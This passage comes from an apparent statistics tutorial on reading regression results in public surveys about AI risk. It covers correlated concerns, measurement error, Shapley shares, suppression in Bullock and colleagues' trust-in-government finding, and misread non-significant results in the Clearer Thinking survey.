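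A larger sample helps, but it is expensive. To give each concern an 80% chance of reaching significance, the survey would need about 1,975 people, almost five times as many.

Removing correlated concerns from the model changes what the coefficients mean. If the analyst kept only four of the 16 concerns, each would have a coefficient of 0.20 and almost certainly be significant. Those four would look like strong drivers only because their coefficients would also reflect the twelve missing concerns, and any other four would give the same result.

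### Testing concerns together

A joint test checks whether a group of predictors together explains anything, without having to separate each one's contribution. In the example of 16 concerns, the four supposed drivers alone would explain 41% of the variance in perceived danger, and adding the other twelve would raise this to 49%. At the assumed correlations, a joint test of the twelve gives a p-value far below 0.001, so it would be wrong to call them non-drivers. An analyst can choose groups in advance, such as economic harms, misuse and loss of control, and test each one.

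The test can't show which concern in the group matters, or whether any of them has a separate effect. Suppose that a general worry about AI affects all 16 ratings and also makes people see AI as dangerous, while no concern has an effect of its own. If general worry correlates 0.72 with perceived danger and 0.69 with each concern, the correlations are the same as in the example, and the regression again gives each concern a coefficient of 0.061. The same data could therefore come from 16 small separate effects or from general worry alone.

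Researchers can combine concerns that rise and fall together into a single score. Palm and colleagues combined eight concerns this way and tested which characteristics went with higher scores. People who used AI tools scored 0.26 points lower on the 7-point scale, and women scored 0.27 points higher. A combined score suits such questions because it averages out much of the noise in single answers, but it can't show which concern drives overall AI risk perception.

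A bifactor model divides each answer into a part due to general worry (the general factor), a part specific to one concern or group of concerns, and random error. The analyst can then test whether the part specific to job worry predicts perceived danger after accounting for general worry.

The part of an answer that is specific to one concern may be very small. In the example, the general factor accounts for 48% of the variance in answers to each question. If a single question has a reliability of 0.60, meaning that 60% of the variance reflects real differences between people, random error accounts for another 40%, leaving only 12% for worry about jobs in particular. Asking three questions about each concern would help, but 16 concerns would then require 48 questions, and tired respondents answer less carefully.

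### When a survey measures one concern badly

Error in survey answers can also make a concern look like a separate driver when it isn't one. Researchers usually test whether a concern matters separately by holding the other concerns constant, but a regression can only hold constant the measured answers, including their errors. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data in which people rated how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40. Holding these ratings constant should have removed the link between ice cream sales and deaths, but a significant link remained in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. Holding the recorded temperature constant removed it.

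An invented example applies this to AI. Worry about losing control of AI correlates 0.50 with perceived danger and is the only concern that affects it. Worry about misinformation has no effect, but it correlates 0.70 with worry about control, and so 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 with perceived danger. The survey measures misinformation worry perfectly but control worry with a reliability of 0.70. Measurement error multiplies each correlation that involves control worry by the square root of 0.70, or 0.84. The correlation with perceived danger falls to 0.42 and the correlation with misinformation worry to 0.59. The regression then gives

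$$\beta_{\text{misinformation}} = \frac{0.35 - 0.42 \times 0.59}{1 - 0.59^2} \approx 0.16$$

The true figure is zero, but the survey measures worry about control imperfectly, so the regression attributes part of that worry's effect to the concern correlated with it.

A larger sample makes this problem worse. The false coefficient would be significant in about 29% of surveys of 100 people, 82% of surveys of 400 and nearly all surveys of 2,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern in their calculations. When reliability is 0.40 and the control variable correlates fairly weakly (0.20) with both the predictor and the outcome, a study of 30,000 people would show a false separate effect 76% of the time. A survey large enough to solve the problem of the 16 concerns could therefore produce more false drivers among them.

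Differences in reliability between concerns can change which one appears to matter most. If the reliability of control worry in the example dropped to 0.40, its coefficient would be 0.20 and the coefficient for misinformation would be 0.26. Misinformation, which has no effect, would look like the stronger driver because the survey measured it more reliably. If both had a reliability of 0.40, control worry would have the larger coefficient again, at 0.28 to 0.14. People probably rate the clearest and most familiar concerns most consistently, which would favour misinformation or job loss over something as abstract as superintelligence.

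Westfall and Yarkoni also reported that false findings are most common at moderate reliability and less common at very low or very high reliability. This suggested that a mediocre measure of a control variable might be worse than a terrible one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced the result to an assumption that the predictor and the control variable are equally reliable. When only the control variable's reliability changes, the false association shrinks steadily as the measure improves. Controlling for an imperfect measure still leaves some of the false association, and they argue that researchers need to do more than mention measurement error as a limitation.

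The usual remedy is a latent variable model, which estimates the underlying concern from several questions and corrects the correlations for the error in each question. In the example, dividing the two weakened correlations by 0.84 restores 0.50 and 0.70, and the coefficient for misinformation returns to zero. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. An analyst who assumed 0.80 instead of the true 0.70 would still find a false coefficient of about 0.08. When a survey has only one question per concern, the analyst can at least try a range of plausible reliabilities and report whether the conclusion holds. The correction also makes the coefficients less precise, so it needs a larger sample.

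Latent variable models handle answering style less well, because a habit of choosing extreme answers is consistent across questions and looks like a real difference between people. The Clearer Thinking survey may have this problem. If the errors in two answers are unrelated, the answers can't correlate more strongly than their average reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni regard a reliability of 0.40 as fairly typical for a single question in psychology, but the average correlation between the survey's 16 concerns was 0.48. Either these questions are more reliable than usual or part of their error is shared.

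### What a Shapley share measures

Another way to handle overlapping predictors is to divide the variance they explain together among them. A Shapley decomposition adds the predictors to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much $R^2$ rises when each one enters. A predictor's share is its average contribution across all the orders.

In the earlier example of two concerns, job worry raises $R^2$ by 0.250 if it enters the model first and by 0.054 if it enters second, an average of 0.152. Inequality worry raises it by 0.203 or 0.007, an average of 0.105. Together they explain 0.257 of the variance, 59% of it attributed to job worry and 41% to inequality worry. This is a fairer summary than "one driver and one non-driver" because it includes the variance that the two concerns jointly explain.

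The shares don't measure causes, however. In the example with worry about control and misinformation, if the survey measured both perfectly, the regression would correctly give misinformation a coefficient of zero. Misinformation would still get about a quarter of the explained variance, because it predicts perceived danger whenever it enters the model first.

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, applied the method to a survey of over 1,500 American workers, in which 42% said AI was a threat to the availability or quality of jobs and 24% said it was a threat to their own career. According to EIG's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, pessimistic beliefs explain "about 47 percent of worries about AI and the labor market". AI use explains another 37 to 38%, and personal characteristics such as income and age explain 16 to 17%.

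These figures add up to about 100%, so they are shares of the variance that the model explains, not of all the differences in worry between workers. If the model explained only 10% of those differences, beliefs would account for 4.7% of them, not 47%. The figures also don't mean that 47% of worried workers are worried because of their beliefs.

EIG's published summary doesn't give the $R^2$, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. Workers who don't use AI, 33% of the sample, were 31 percentage points more likely to call AI a threat to jobs. If that is a simple gap between the two groups, AI use alone explains

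$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.67 \times 0.31^2}{0.42 \times 0.58} \approx 9\%$$

of the variance. The Shapley contribution of AI use should be no larger than this unless suppression is at work, and it makes up 37% of what the model explains. The whole model therefore explains at most about 24% of the variance, and beliefs at most about 11%. For worry about one's own career, the gap was 18 points. The same calculation gives at most about 10% for the model and 5% for beliefs.

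The comparison between beliefs and AI use also depends on how many questions went into each group. The four belief questions contribute about 12% each on average, while AI use is a single variable that contributes about 37%. EIG acknowledges that AI use is the strongest single predictor but emphasises the beliefs. Adding a fifth question about pessimism would probably have raised the beliefs' share, even if nobody's reasons for worrying had changed.

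It is also unclear whether the beliefs cause the worry. One of the four, that good jobs are hard to find, is close in meaning to the outcome, a threat to "the availability or quality of jobs". Another is dissatisfaction with one's career, which could be a result of the worry. Gallup, which surveys the same workers repeatedly, found that their job satisfaction was 0.19 standard deviations lower when they thought their job was at least somewhat likely to be eliminated than when they had no such concern. The same doubt applies to AI use. EIG suggests that using AI may reduce fear by making its limitations more obvious, but workers who fear AI may also be less willing to use it.

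## Recognising suppression and reversed signs

Overlap between predictors usually shrinks their coefficients, as it did with job worry and the 16 concerns. Under suppression, a coefficient instead grows or changes sign, and readers cannot detect this from the regression table alone.

The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed contains a clear case of suppression. Their index of trust in government has almost no raw correlation with support for slowing down AI (r = -0.05), but its coefficient is +0.23 in a regression that also includes trust in AI companies and trust in AI technology. In their abstract, they summarise the result as "Individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation". Whether that is right depends on some arithmetic and then on a judgement about causes.

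### Three forms of suppression

With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the raw correlations of two predictors with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ for their correlation with each other, the earlier two-predictor formula reads

$$\beta_1 = \frac{r_1 - r_2\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2} \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - r_1\,r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

In **classical suppression**, a predictor improves the prediction even though it has no correlation with the outcome. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed this in 1941 and chose the word "suppressor" because such a variable suppresses irrelevant variance in another predictor. In Horst's example, as retold in *The Perils of Partialling* (Lynam, Hoyle and Newman, 2006), a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better once the regression included a test of verbal ability. Pilots needed verbal skill to read the mechanical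 test's instructions, so part of their score on it had nothing to do with flying.

In surveys, a habit of agreeing with any statement can act as a suppressor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this habit correlates 0.50 with an agree-disagree measure of job worry and not at all with a 0-to-10 rating of AI's danger, while job worry correlates 0.40 with the danger rating. Adding the habit to a model that predicts the danger rating from job worry raises the standardized coefficient for job worry from 0.40 to 0.53. The habit gets a coefficient of -0.27, although it is uncorrelated with the danger rating.

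**Negative suppression.** Both predictors correlate positively with the outcome, but the weaker one gets a negative coefficient. According to the formula, $\beta_2$ is below zero whenever

$$r_{12} > \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

The condition that reverses the sign of one coefficient also makes $\beta_1$ larger than $r_1$. The earlier example met this condition because the ratio, 0.33, was below the 0.50 correlation between the two worries. Plagiarism worry therefore got a negative coefficient, and the coefficient for misinformation worry rose from 0.60 to 0.67.

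Even experienced analysts can miss that suppression can happen when all three correlations are positive. Allison (2022), who teaches regression, describes in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?* first saying no when a lecturer asked whether this was possible, then discovering the mistake.

In **cooperative suppression**, both coefficients are larger in magnitude than the raw correlations. This happens when two predictors both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, or when they correlate with the outcome in opposite directions and positively with each other. Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, call it reciprocal suppression. Suppose people who follow AI closely tend to be both more worried and more enthusiastic, so that worry and enthusiasm correlate 0.30. Worry correlates 0.40 with perceived danger and enthusiasm -0.30. With both in the model, the coefficients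 are 0.54 and -0.46, because each predictor had been hiding part of the other's association with perceived danger.

AI concerns correlate positively with each other and, as a rule, with perceived danger, so negative suppression is the form to expect among them. In a model with two concerns that correlate 0.48, the average in the Clearer Thinking survey, the weaker concern gets a negative coefficient only if its raw correlation with perceived danger is less than about half the other's. With all 16 concerns in the model, the margin is far thinner. If every pair correlates 0.48, a concern gets a negative coefficient whenever its raw correlation is below

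$$\frac{16 \times 0.48}{1 + 15 \times 0.48} \approx 94\%$$

of the average for the 16. Say fifteen concerns correlate about 0.51 with perceived danger and one correlates 0.40. In a survey of 403 people, that one would have a coefficient of about -0.13 and a p-value of about 0.006. An analyst could then report that this worry makes people see AI as less dangerous, although people who have it tend to see AI as clearly more dangerous. Even if all 16 correlations were truly equal, chance would give one or two of the concerns a negative coefficient.

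### Rebuilding the coefficient for trust in government

Bullock and colleagues published the correlations between their measures, so anyone can trace how trust in government went from -0.05 to +0.23. The ones that matter are:

| | Trust in government (index) | Trust in AI companies | Trust in AI technology | Support for slowing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | -0.05 |
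| Trust in AI companies | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | -0.41 |
| Trust in AI technology | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1 | -0.46 |

In a regression on standardised variables, each predictor's raw correlation with the outcome equals its own coefficient plus the other coefficients, each multiplied by the correlation between the two predictors. With three predictors there are three equations:

$$-0.05 = \beta_{\text{gov}} + 0.50\,\beta_{\text{comp}} + 0.39\,\beta_{\text{AI}}$$
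$$-0.41 = 0.50\,\beta_{\text{gov}} + \beta_{\text{comp}} + 0.67\,\beta_{\text{AI}}$$
$$-0.46 = 0.39\,\beta_{\text{gov}} + 0.67\,\beta_{\text{comp}} + \beta_{\text{AI}}$$

The solution is +0.23 for government, -0.29 for companies and -0.36 for AI technology, close to the published coefficients of +0.23, -0.27 and -0.37. The published model also includes age, income, political orientation and other controls, which evidently had little to do with the change of sign.

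Putting the solution back into the first equation shows where the raw correlation came from:

$$0.23 - 0.14 - 0.14 = -0.05$$

People who trust the government more also tend to trust AI companies and AI technology more, and people who trust those tend to oppose a slowdown. These two negative parts slightly outweigh the positive one.

A reasonable worry is that this result depends on how the team measured trust in government. Their index averages three questions, only one of which asks about trust directly. As a check, they reran the models with that question alone. It correlates -0.28 with support for slowing AI, 0.68 with trust in companies and 0.62 with trust in AI technology. Here are the coefficients for both versions as the other predictors enter, calculated from the published correlations:

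| Other predictors in the model | Government index | Single trust question |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.05 | -0.28 |
| Trust in companies | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Trust in AI technology | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Both | +0.23 | +0.11 |
| Both, plus demographics (published) | +0.23 | +0.09 |

The reconstruction is close again, but the single question's coefficient changes differently as the other trust measures are added. Adding either one brings it to about zero, and it becomes positive only when both are added. The published coefficient of +0.09 is significant (p is about 0.02) but less than half the index's.

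The team did check for collinearity and concluded that it was not a concern, because all the variance inflation factors (VIFs) were below 5, with a mean of 1.9. This was correct for precision, since the index has a VIF of only about 1.3 beside the other two trust measures. But a VIF takes no account of the outcome, so it can't detect a change of sign, and in this model the sign reversed completely despite a low VIF.

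The earlier sign change in the coefficient for trust in companies, from -0.11 to +0.05 on bans, deserves much less attention. The raw correlation is -0.26, but holding perceived risk alone constant brings it to -0.01, leaving almost no association. The step from there to +0.05 is well within sampling error, so it would be a mistake to conclude that trusting AI companies makes people want bans.

Another reversal is probably a copying error. In the preprint's main table, more frequent encounters with AI are associated with less support for a slowdown in the first model (-0.16) and more support in the last (+0.16). The last figure and its t-statistic, 5.53, are identical to those for trust in government in the same column. The published correlations imply a coefficient of about -0.04, and the team's robustness table gives -0.03. The +0.16 is therefore weak evidence that familiarity with AI is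 linked to caution.

### What the positive coefficient could mean

The most favourable reading is that the regression uncovered a real effect. Some people trust most institutions, which raises their trust in both the government and AI companies and makes a slowdown seem less necessary to them. If so, the raw correlation mixes the effect of trusting the government with the effect of being trusting in general, and holding the other kinds of trust constant separates them. *Suppressor Effects*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with Head Start, a US programme for poor young children. Children in the programme do worse at school than middle-class children outside it, so participation correlates negatively with achievement even if the programme helps. Comparing children from similar backgrounds would show any benefit.

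The survey's wording makes this more plausible. The direct question about trust in government shares its opening words and sliding scale with one of the questions about companies, so some of the overlap probably comes from how people use the slider. A classical suppressor removes this kind of overlap. Suppression in political attitudes can also be consistent across samples. Costello and Lilienfeld (2021), in *Social and Economic Political Ideology Consistently Operate as Mutual Suppressors*, found it in three samples with 1,487 people in total. Controlling for either social or economic ideology strengthened the other's relations with outcomes such as authoritarianism and cognitive rigidity.

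The objection that the coefficient describes people who hardly exist, those who trust the government but not the companies, is right only at the extremes. If the answers follow bell curves, the published correlations imply that roughly 11% of respondents, or 120 people, would be above average in trust in government and below average in trust in both companies and AI technology. Only about four people in the whole survey would be at least one standard deviation above average on government and one below on companies, so the model's prediction for a firm believer in government who deeply distrusts AI companies is mostly extrapolation.

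A more serious problem is that it is unclear what the index measures once the regression has removed what the index shares with the other kinds of trust. Lynam and colleagues call this the most underappreciated danger of regression with overlapping predictors. They examined the problem in 696 prison inmates, using pairs of correlated scales. When they removed what the two halves of a psychopathy checklist shared, one half's pattern of correlations with personality traits barely changed (a similarity of 0.98), but the other's hardly resembled the original (0.20).

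The government index keeps about 74% of its variance when the other two trust measures enter the model, and the single trust question keeps about 49%. But two of the index's three questions ask whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting any government. The trust question correlates -0.28 with support for a slowdown and the whole index -0.05, so the two questions about power must correlate at about +0.06 on average. The remaining part of the index is therefore probably closer to "regulation would work" than to "I trust the government". Bullock and colleagues describe the index as a proxy for governments' competence to regulate AI and caution against reading more into it.

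The size of the government coefficient is also uncertain, because the survey measures all three kinds of trust with error. If Cronbach's alpha (0.64 for government, 0.76 for companies and 0.90 for AI technology) is a fair estimate of reliability, correcting the correlations for this error changes the coefficients to about +0.54, -0.70 and -0.20. The government coefficient stays positive but more than doubles, and trust in companies replaces trust in AI technology as the strongest predictor.

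A reconstruction cannot show which causal diagram is right. If general trustfulness produces the overlap, the other trust measures are proxies for a confounder, and +0.23 is the better estimate of the effect. But trust in government may make people trust AI companies, perhaps because they assume regulators keep the companies honest. In that case, trust in companies is a mediator, and the total effect is closer to the raw -0.05.

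When adding a control variable makes a coefficient larger, the new estimate can be further from the true effect. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) examines suppression from a causal perspective, and an invented example shows why that is necessary. Suppose a gloomy temperament raises both job worry and perceived danger, which correlate at 0.30, and job worry has no effect on perceived danger. Working in a call centre raises job worry (r = 0.50) but is unrelated to perceived danger. Adding occupation to the model raises the coefficient for job worry from 0.30 to 0.40, although the true effect is zero. Temperament accounts for a larger share of the differences in job worry among people with the same occupation, so controlling for occupation makes the confounding worse.

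### The abstract's sentence and a campaign's choices

The sentence in the abstract is wrong as a comparison between people. People with higher scores on the government index support a slowdown about as much as everyone else, and people who say they trust governments support it less. One could defend the sentence by taking "favor" to mean support above the midpoint of the 7-point scale, since the predicted support of a respondent one standard deviation above average on the trust question is about 4.35. But the prediction for someone one standard deviation below average is higher, at about 5.23.

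An accurate version would be: "Among people who trust AI companies and AI technology equally, those with more confidence in government regulation support slowing AI somewhat more." This wording describes the comparison that the regression makes.

Given the raw correlations, people who trust governments are a poor first audience for a campaign seeking likely supporters. The positive coefficient suggests that a campaign trying to change minds could argue that regulators are able to control AI, as long as the message doesn't also reassure people about the companies. If the message worked this way, a rise of one standard deviation in the index would add about a third of a point to support on the 7-point scale, but the gain could vanish if trust in the companies and the technology rose too. Finding out which would happen requires an experiment that assigns the message at random and then measures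 all three kinds of trust.

The change of sign also does not mean that trust in government matters only among people who distrust companies. That would be an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Lynam and colleagues note that researchers have confused interactions with suppression. The regression here assumes that trust in government has the same effect at every level of trust in companies, so it provides no evidence that a campaign should target people who distrust companies.

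### Checking a coefficient before interpreting it

1. **Compare each coefficient with its raw correlation.** A coefficient that is larger than the correlation, or has the opposite sign, needs an explanation. Lynam and colleagues recommend always publishing both and pointing out any suppression. They also warn against picking whichever of the two fits the theory, since the raw variable and the remainder are different variables. In the trust example, an analyst would be doing this by quoting -0.41 for companies and +0.23 for government side by side.

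2. **Add the predictors one at a time, and in more than one order.** Bullock and colleagues added all three trust measures in a single step, so their regression tables can't show which one reversed the sign. Software that chooses predictors automatically is no substitute. *Suppression situations in multiple linear regression* shows that forward, backward and stepwise selection can all fail to detect suppression. Screening out predictors with weak raw correlations is no better, and Allison advises against it. That rule would have discarded the government index, whose raw correlation is not significant, before it could reach a t-statistic of 7.3.

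3. **Look at the joint distribution.** A cross-tabulation of trust in government against trust in companies, each split into low, middle and high, shows how many people are in the cells that the coefficient describes. The bell-curve estimate of 11% is only a stand-in for this. The survey data are public, so an analyst can count the actual respondents and check whether support for a slowdown rises with trust in government within each level of trust in companies.

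4. **Draw the causal diagram and say which effect the coefficient estimates.** Okubo's advice to report an estimate for each plausible diagram means, in this case, giving the coefficient with and without trust in companies. When no diagram explains why the sign changed, the safest conclusion concerns the group of predictors as a whole. In this survey, adding the three trust measures raised the explained variance in support for a slowdown from 8% to 28%, and that finding doesn't depend on how the regression divides the credit among them.

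## Reading a non-significant result

Many coefficients in a table of AI concerns are small, with the expected sign and p-values above 0.05. Analysts tend to read them as evidence that the corresponding concerns don't matter.

A p-value above 0.05 means only that zero fits the data reasonably well. Other values may fit as well or better. The invented coefficient for worry about AI-written school essays was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.05. Testing that estimate against several possible true values gives:

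| Hypothesised true coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.005 |

The data fit a true coefficient of 0.12 just as well as they fit zero, and they fit 0.10 better. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that any p-value below 1 means some other hypothesis fits the data better than the one being tested. They add that the p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including that nobody picked the result for publication because of its p-value.

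Misreading these results is very common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles from ten journals that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% explicitly say the study may have missed a real effect. The first figure may be a little high because, when an article contained several statements, the team coded the most revealing one, which was often mistaken. Training doesn't seem to eliminate the problem. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including people with substantial statistical education.

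The opposite mistake is to treat non-significant results as worthless. Abadie's *On Statistical Non-Significance* (2018) argues that they are often more informative than significant ones and that researchers should report them visibly. This is clearest in large samples. With the 14,239 respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, a correlation of 0.02 would be significant (ignoring weighting and differences between countries), so a non-significant one would have to be very close to zero. With the 403 respondents in the Clearer Thinking survey, a correlation has to reach about 0.10 to be significant, and the true correlation could still be 0.15 when the result is non-significant.

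People usually misread a non-significant result in one of four ways: as no effect, as no relationship with a whole group of variables, as a difference between a significant predictor and a non-significant one, or as a failed replication. The Clearer Thinking survey contains examples of the first three. Travis M. reports more numbers and caveats than most survey write-ups do, so readers can check the conclusions.

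### A gain of 0.14 reported as "no difference"

Half of the Clearer Thinking participants saw longer descriptions of the 16 concerns, and their average concern was 0.14 higher on the 0 to 4 scale. Travis M. concludes that the extra information "made no difference to how concerned people are".

The confidence interval is more useful here than the p-value, but calculating it requires a standard deviation, which the report doesn't give. An assumed value of 0.9 is reasonable. The median participant averaged 2.63 and 75% averaged above 2, which in a bell-shaped distribution would imply a standard deviation of about 0.93. With 200 people in one group and 203 in the other, the standard error of the difference is

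$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{203}} \approx 0.09$$

and the 95% interval runs from about -0.04 to 0.32. The p-value is about 0.12.

The descriptions may have done nothing, or they may have raised concern by 0.3 points. In the same report, Travis M. calls the coefficient for being a woman, 0.25, non-negligible, and judging by its p-value, it seems to be in points on the same scale. The interval therefore includes effects of a size the report treats as non-negligible. If the true gain were 0.14 points, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about 34% of the time. Reaching significance 80% of the time would take about 650 people per group.

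Travis M. also states the conclusion more cautiously, saying that basic information seems unlikely to change people's minds "a lot". The data support this version because they make gains much above 0.3 implausible. Whether a gain of up to 0.3 is small enough to ignore depends on a threshold that the researcher should choose in advance, as equivalence tests require. None of the articles Murphy and colleagues examined specified such a threshold.

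The survey's finding on knowledge is better supported. Self-rated knowledge of AI had a rank correlation of -0.06 with overall concern (p = 0.24), with a 95% interval from about -0.16 to 0.04. This rules out anything more than a weak steady trend across the sample. The main limitation, which Travis M. notes, is that only one participant claimed no knowledge and only ten claimed to be experts, so the survey could easily have missed an effect at either extreme.

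### Spirituality, religiosity and a difference nobody tested

Spirituality significantly predicted overall concern in the survey's regression (β = 0.12, p = 0.003), but religiosity did not. Spirituality also correlated with more of the individual concerns than religiosity did. Travis M. infers that greater concern goes along with something associated more with spirituality than with religion.

That inference compares two significance labels instead of two effects. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) explains why this can go wrong. Gelman had given an example in an earlier blog post with almost the same title. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between them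 is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily explain it.

*When differences in significance aren't significant differences*, from Statistics Done Wrong, describes the same reasoning in a study of men's sexual orientation. The researchers singled out the number of older brothers because its effect was significant and the effect of the number of older sisters was not.

The Clearer Thinking survey has published correlations for both traits on only two concerns:

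| Concern | Spirituality | Religiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships with AI | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| AI suffering | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Spirituality correlated with worry about superintelligence (0.20) and armed drones (0.25), and the report gives no matching figures for religiosity. But the report lists a correlation only if it is significant and larger than 0.15, so religiosity's correlation with worry about superintelligence could be 0.14. If spirituality and religiosity correlate 0.60 with each other (an assumption, since the report doesn't say), the difference between 0.20 and 0.14 would have a p-value of about 0.2.

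The gap for armed drones is at least 0.10, because religiosity's correlation must be 0.15 or lower. Under the same assumption, the p-value would be about 0.03 or less. This is only a weak hint of a real difference, because the gap is the largest we can find from the published figures among 16 concerns.

Entering spirituality and religiosity in one regression makes the split between them look sharper, as it did with worry about jobs and worry about inequality. In an invented survey of 374 people, spirituality correlates 0.20 with overall concern, religiosity correlates 0.15, and the two correlate 0.60 with each other. In the regression, spirituality gets a coefficient of 0.17 (p = 0.007) and religiosity 0.05 (p = 0.46), but a direct test of the difference between the coefficients gives a p-value of about 0.27. Analysts should run this test, which is available in statistical software, before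 saying that one concern matters more than another.

### "The replication failed"

The same mistake occurs when the two results come from separate studies. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, Gelman (2019) argues that the problem with significance goes far beyond p-values that are nearly identical. Even p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 can easily come from two runs of the same experiment. They correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. The standard error of the difference between two estimates is √2 times that of either one, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

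Suppose another team repeated the Clearer Thinking description experiment with the same number of people and found a gain of 0.25 instead of 0.14. Their p-value would be about 0.005, against about 0.12 in the original. The two results would be compatible, since the gains differ by 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.13, but a reader who compared only their significance labels would say that the studies conflict. Pooling the studies would give a gain of about 0.20 with a p-value of about 0.002, which is stronger evidence than either provides alone.

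### Three political questions in one model

The regression in the Clearer Thinking survey included measures of participants' general, fiscal and social conservatism, none of which was significant. Travis M. calls this "some evidence" that AI is currently a non-partisan issue. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s version for general readers, presents it as a key takeaway: "AI concern appears to not be a partisan issue."

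But the three measures probably overlap as heavily as many AI concerns do, so each would add little to the other two.

Here is an invented version with 374 people. The three measures correlate 0.80 with each other, and each correlates -0.15 with concern about AI. In a regression with all three, each has a coefficient of -0.06 and a standard error of 0.10, so each is about 0.6 standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.55. An analyst who read down the table would conclude that politics is unrelated to concern. A joint test compares the variance that the three explain together with what chance would produce:

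$$F = \frac{0.026 / 3}{(1 - 0.026) / 370} \approx 3.3$$

Its p-value is about 0.02. Entering any one of the measures alone would give a p-value of about 0.004.

The survey's data could contain a similar pattern, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. They include conservatism's correlations with worry about inequality (-0.22) and bias (-0.16), but the reporting filter would have hidden any correlation of 0.15 or less in size. If the other 14 correlations averaged zero, conservatism's correlation with overall concern would be only about -0.03, but if they were all -0.10, it would be about -0.16.

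Even -0.16 would mean that conservatism explains under 3% of the variance in concern, so Travis M. may well be right that AI concern was not a strongly partisan issue in October 2025. The small raw correlations are better evidence for this than the three non-significant coefficients. The survey's best test would be the correlation between general conservatism and overall concern, with its confidence interval, which the team already has the data to calculate.

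The broader claim that concern "cuts across" demographic divisions needs the same care. The 12 predictors together explained 8% of the variance in concern, or about 5% after adjusting for the number of predictors. If the model used the 374 people who answered every question, a joint test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so demographics as a group do predict concern, but weakly. It is fair to conclude from the survey that demographics explain little of the variation in concern, but not that the two are unrelated.

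### Designing a study whose null result means something

A non-significant result is most useful when the researchers have ruled out the mundane explanations for it. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024), a guide for survey experimenters, describes seven ways a study can miss a real effect. Several of them could apply to the Clearer Thinking description experiment.

Estimates of inattentive respondents in survey experiments often range from 15% to 40%. If a quarter of participants skip the long descriptions, a gain of 0.20 among readers will show up as 0.15 overall, and detecting it will take almost 80% more people. Kane recommends asking attention questions before the experiment starts and checking whether the effect is larger among attentive people. Dropping people who fail a check given after the descriptions is risky. If frightening descriptions make anxious people stop reading, this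 would remove anxious people from only one group, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

**Treatment strength.** The text has to change what it is supposed to change. A manipulation check, a question asked after the text, measures directly whether it did. Kane reports that well under half of published political science experiments include one. In the Clearer Thinking experiment, the groups differed only in the extra detail, which many participants had probably seen before, since 74% reported at least moderate knowledge of AI. Kane calls this pre-treatment. It can make a message look weak in an experiment because the message has already had its effect outside. Travis M. similarly suggests that participants may already have had stable views.

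A ceiling effect can produce a non-significant result because people who already choose the top answer can't move any higher. Travis M. also raises this possibility. The median average of 2.63 out of 4 suggests that most participants had room to become more concerned overall, but they had less room on misinformation, the top-ranked concern. Researchers can check the control group's average and, when designing the survey, offer more extreme answers at the top of the scale.

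To have enough power, researchers should choose a sample large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter, then allow for inattention and any subgroups they plan to compare. Asking the outcome question both before and after participants read the text also helps. The Clearer Thinking survey asked about general concern at the start. If those answers correlated 0.70 with the average of the 16 ratings (an assumed figure), adjusting for them would cut the standard error from 0.09 to about 0.064, which is equivalent to nearly doubling the sample.

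Kane's other two explanations are a noisy outcome measure and effects that cancel out. The average of 16 ratings is unlikely to be very noisy. Cancelling is more plausible, because some of the long descriptions contained reassurance as well as warnings. The one on AI suffering begins with the caveat that AIs are not conscious as far as we know, while the one on superintelligence closes with the possible end of all life on earth. Reporting the gain for each concern separately would show whether the effects went in opposite directions. Kane advises researchers to preregister such checks, so that the checks don't become a search for a significant result.

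### An experiment that tested its own sensitivity

Another safeguard is to include a treatment that ought to work. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science or AI and asked for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages about it.

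Four groups each read a text about either large language models or recommendation systems, in either anthropomorphic or plain wording. One anthropomorphic passage stated that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do"; the plain version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read the "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic AI risks. If that packet had also had no effect, a null result for wording would have been very weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

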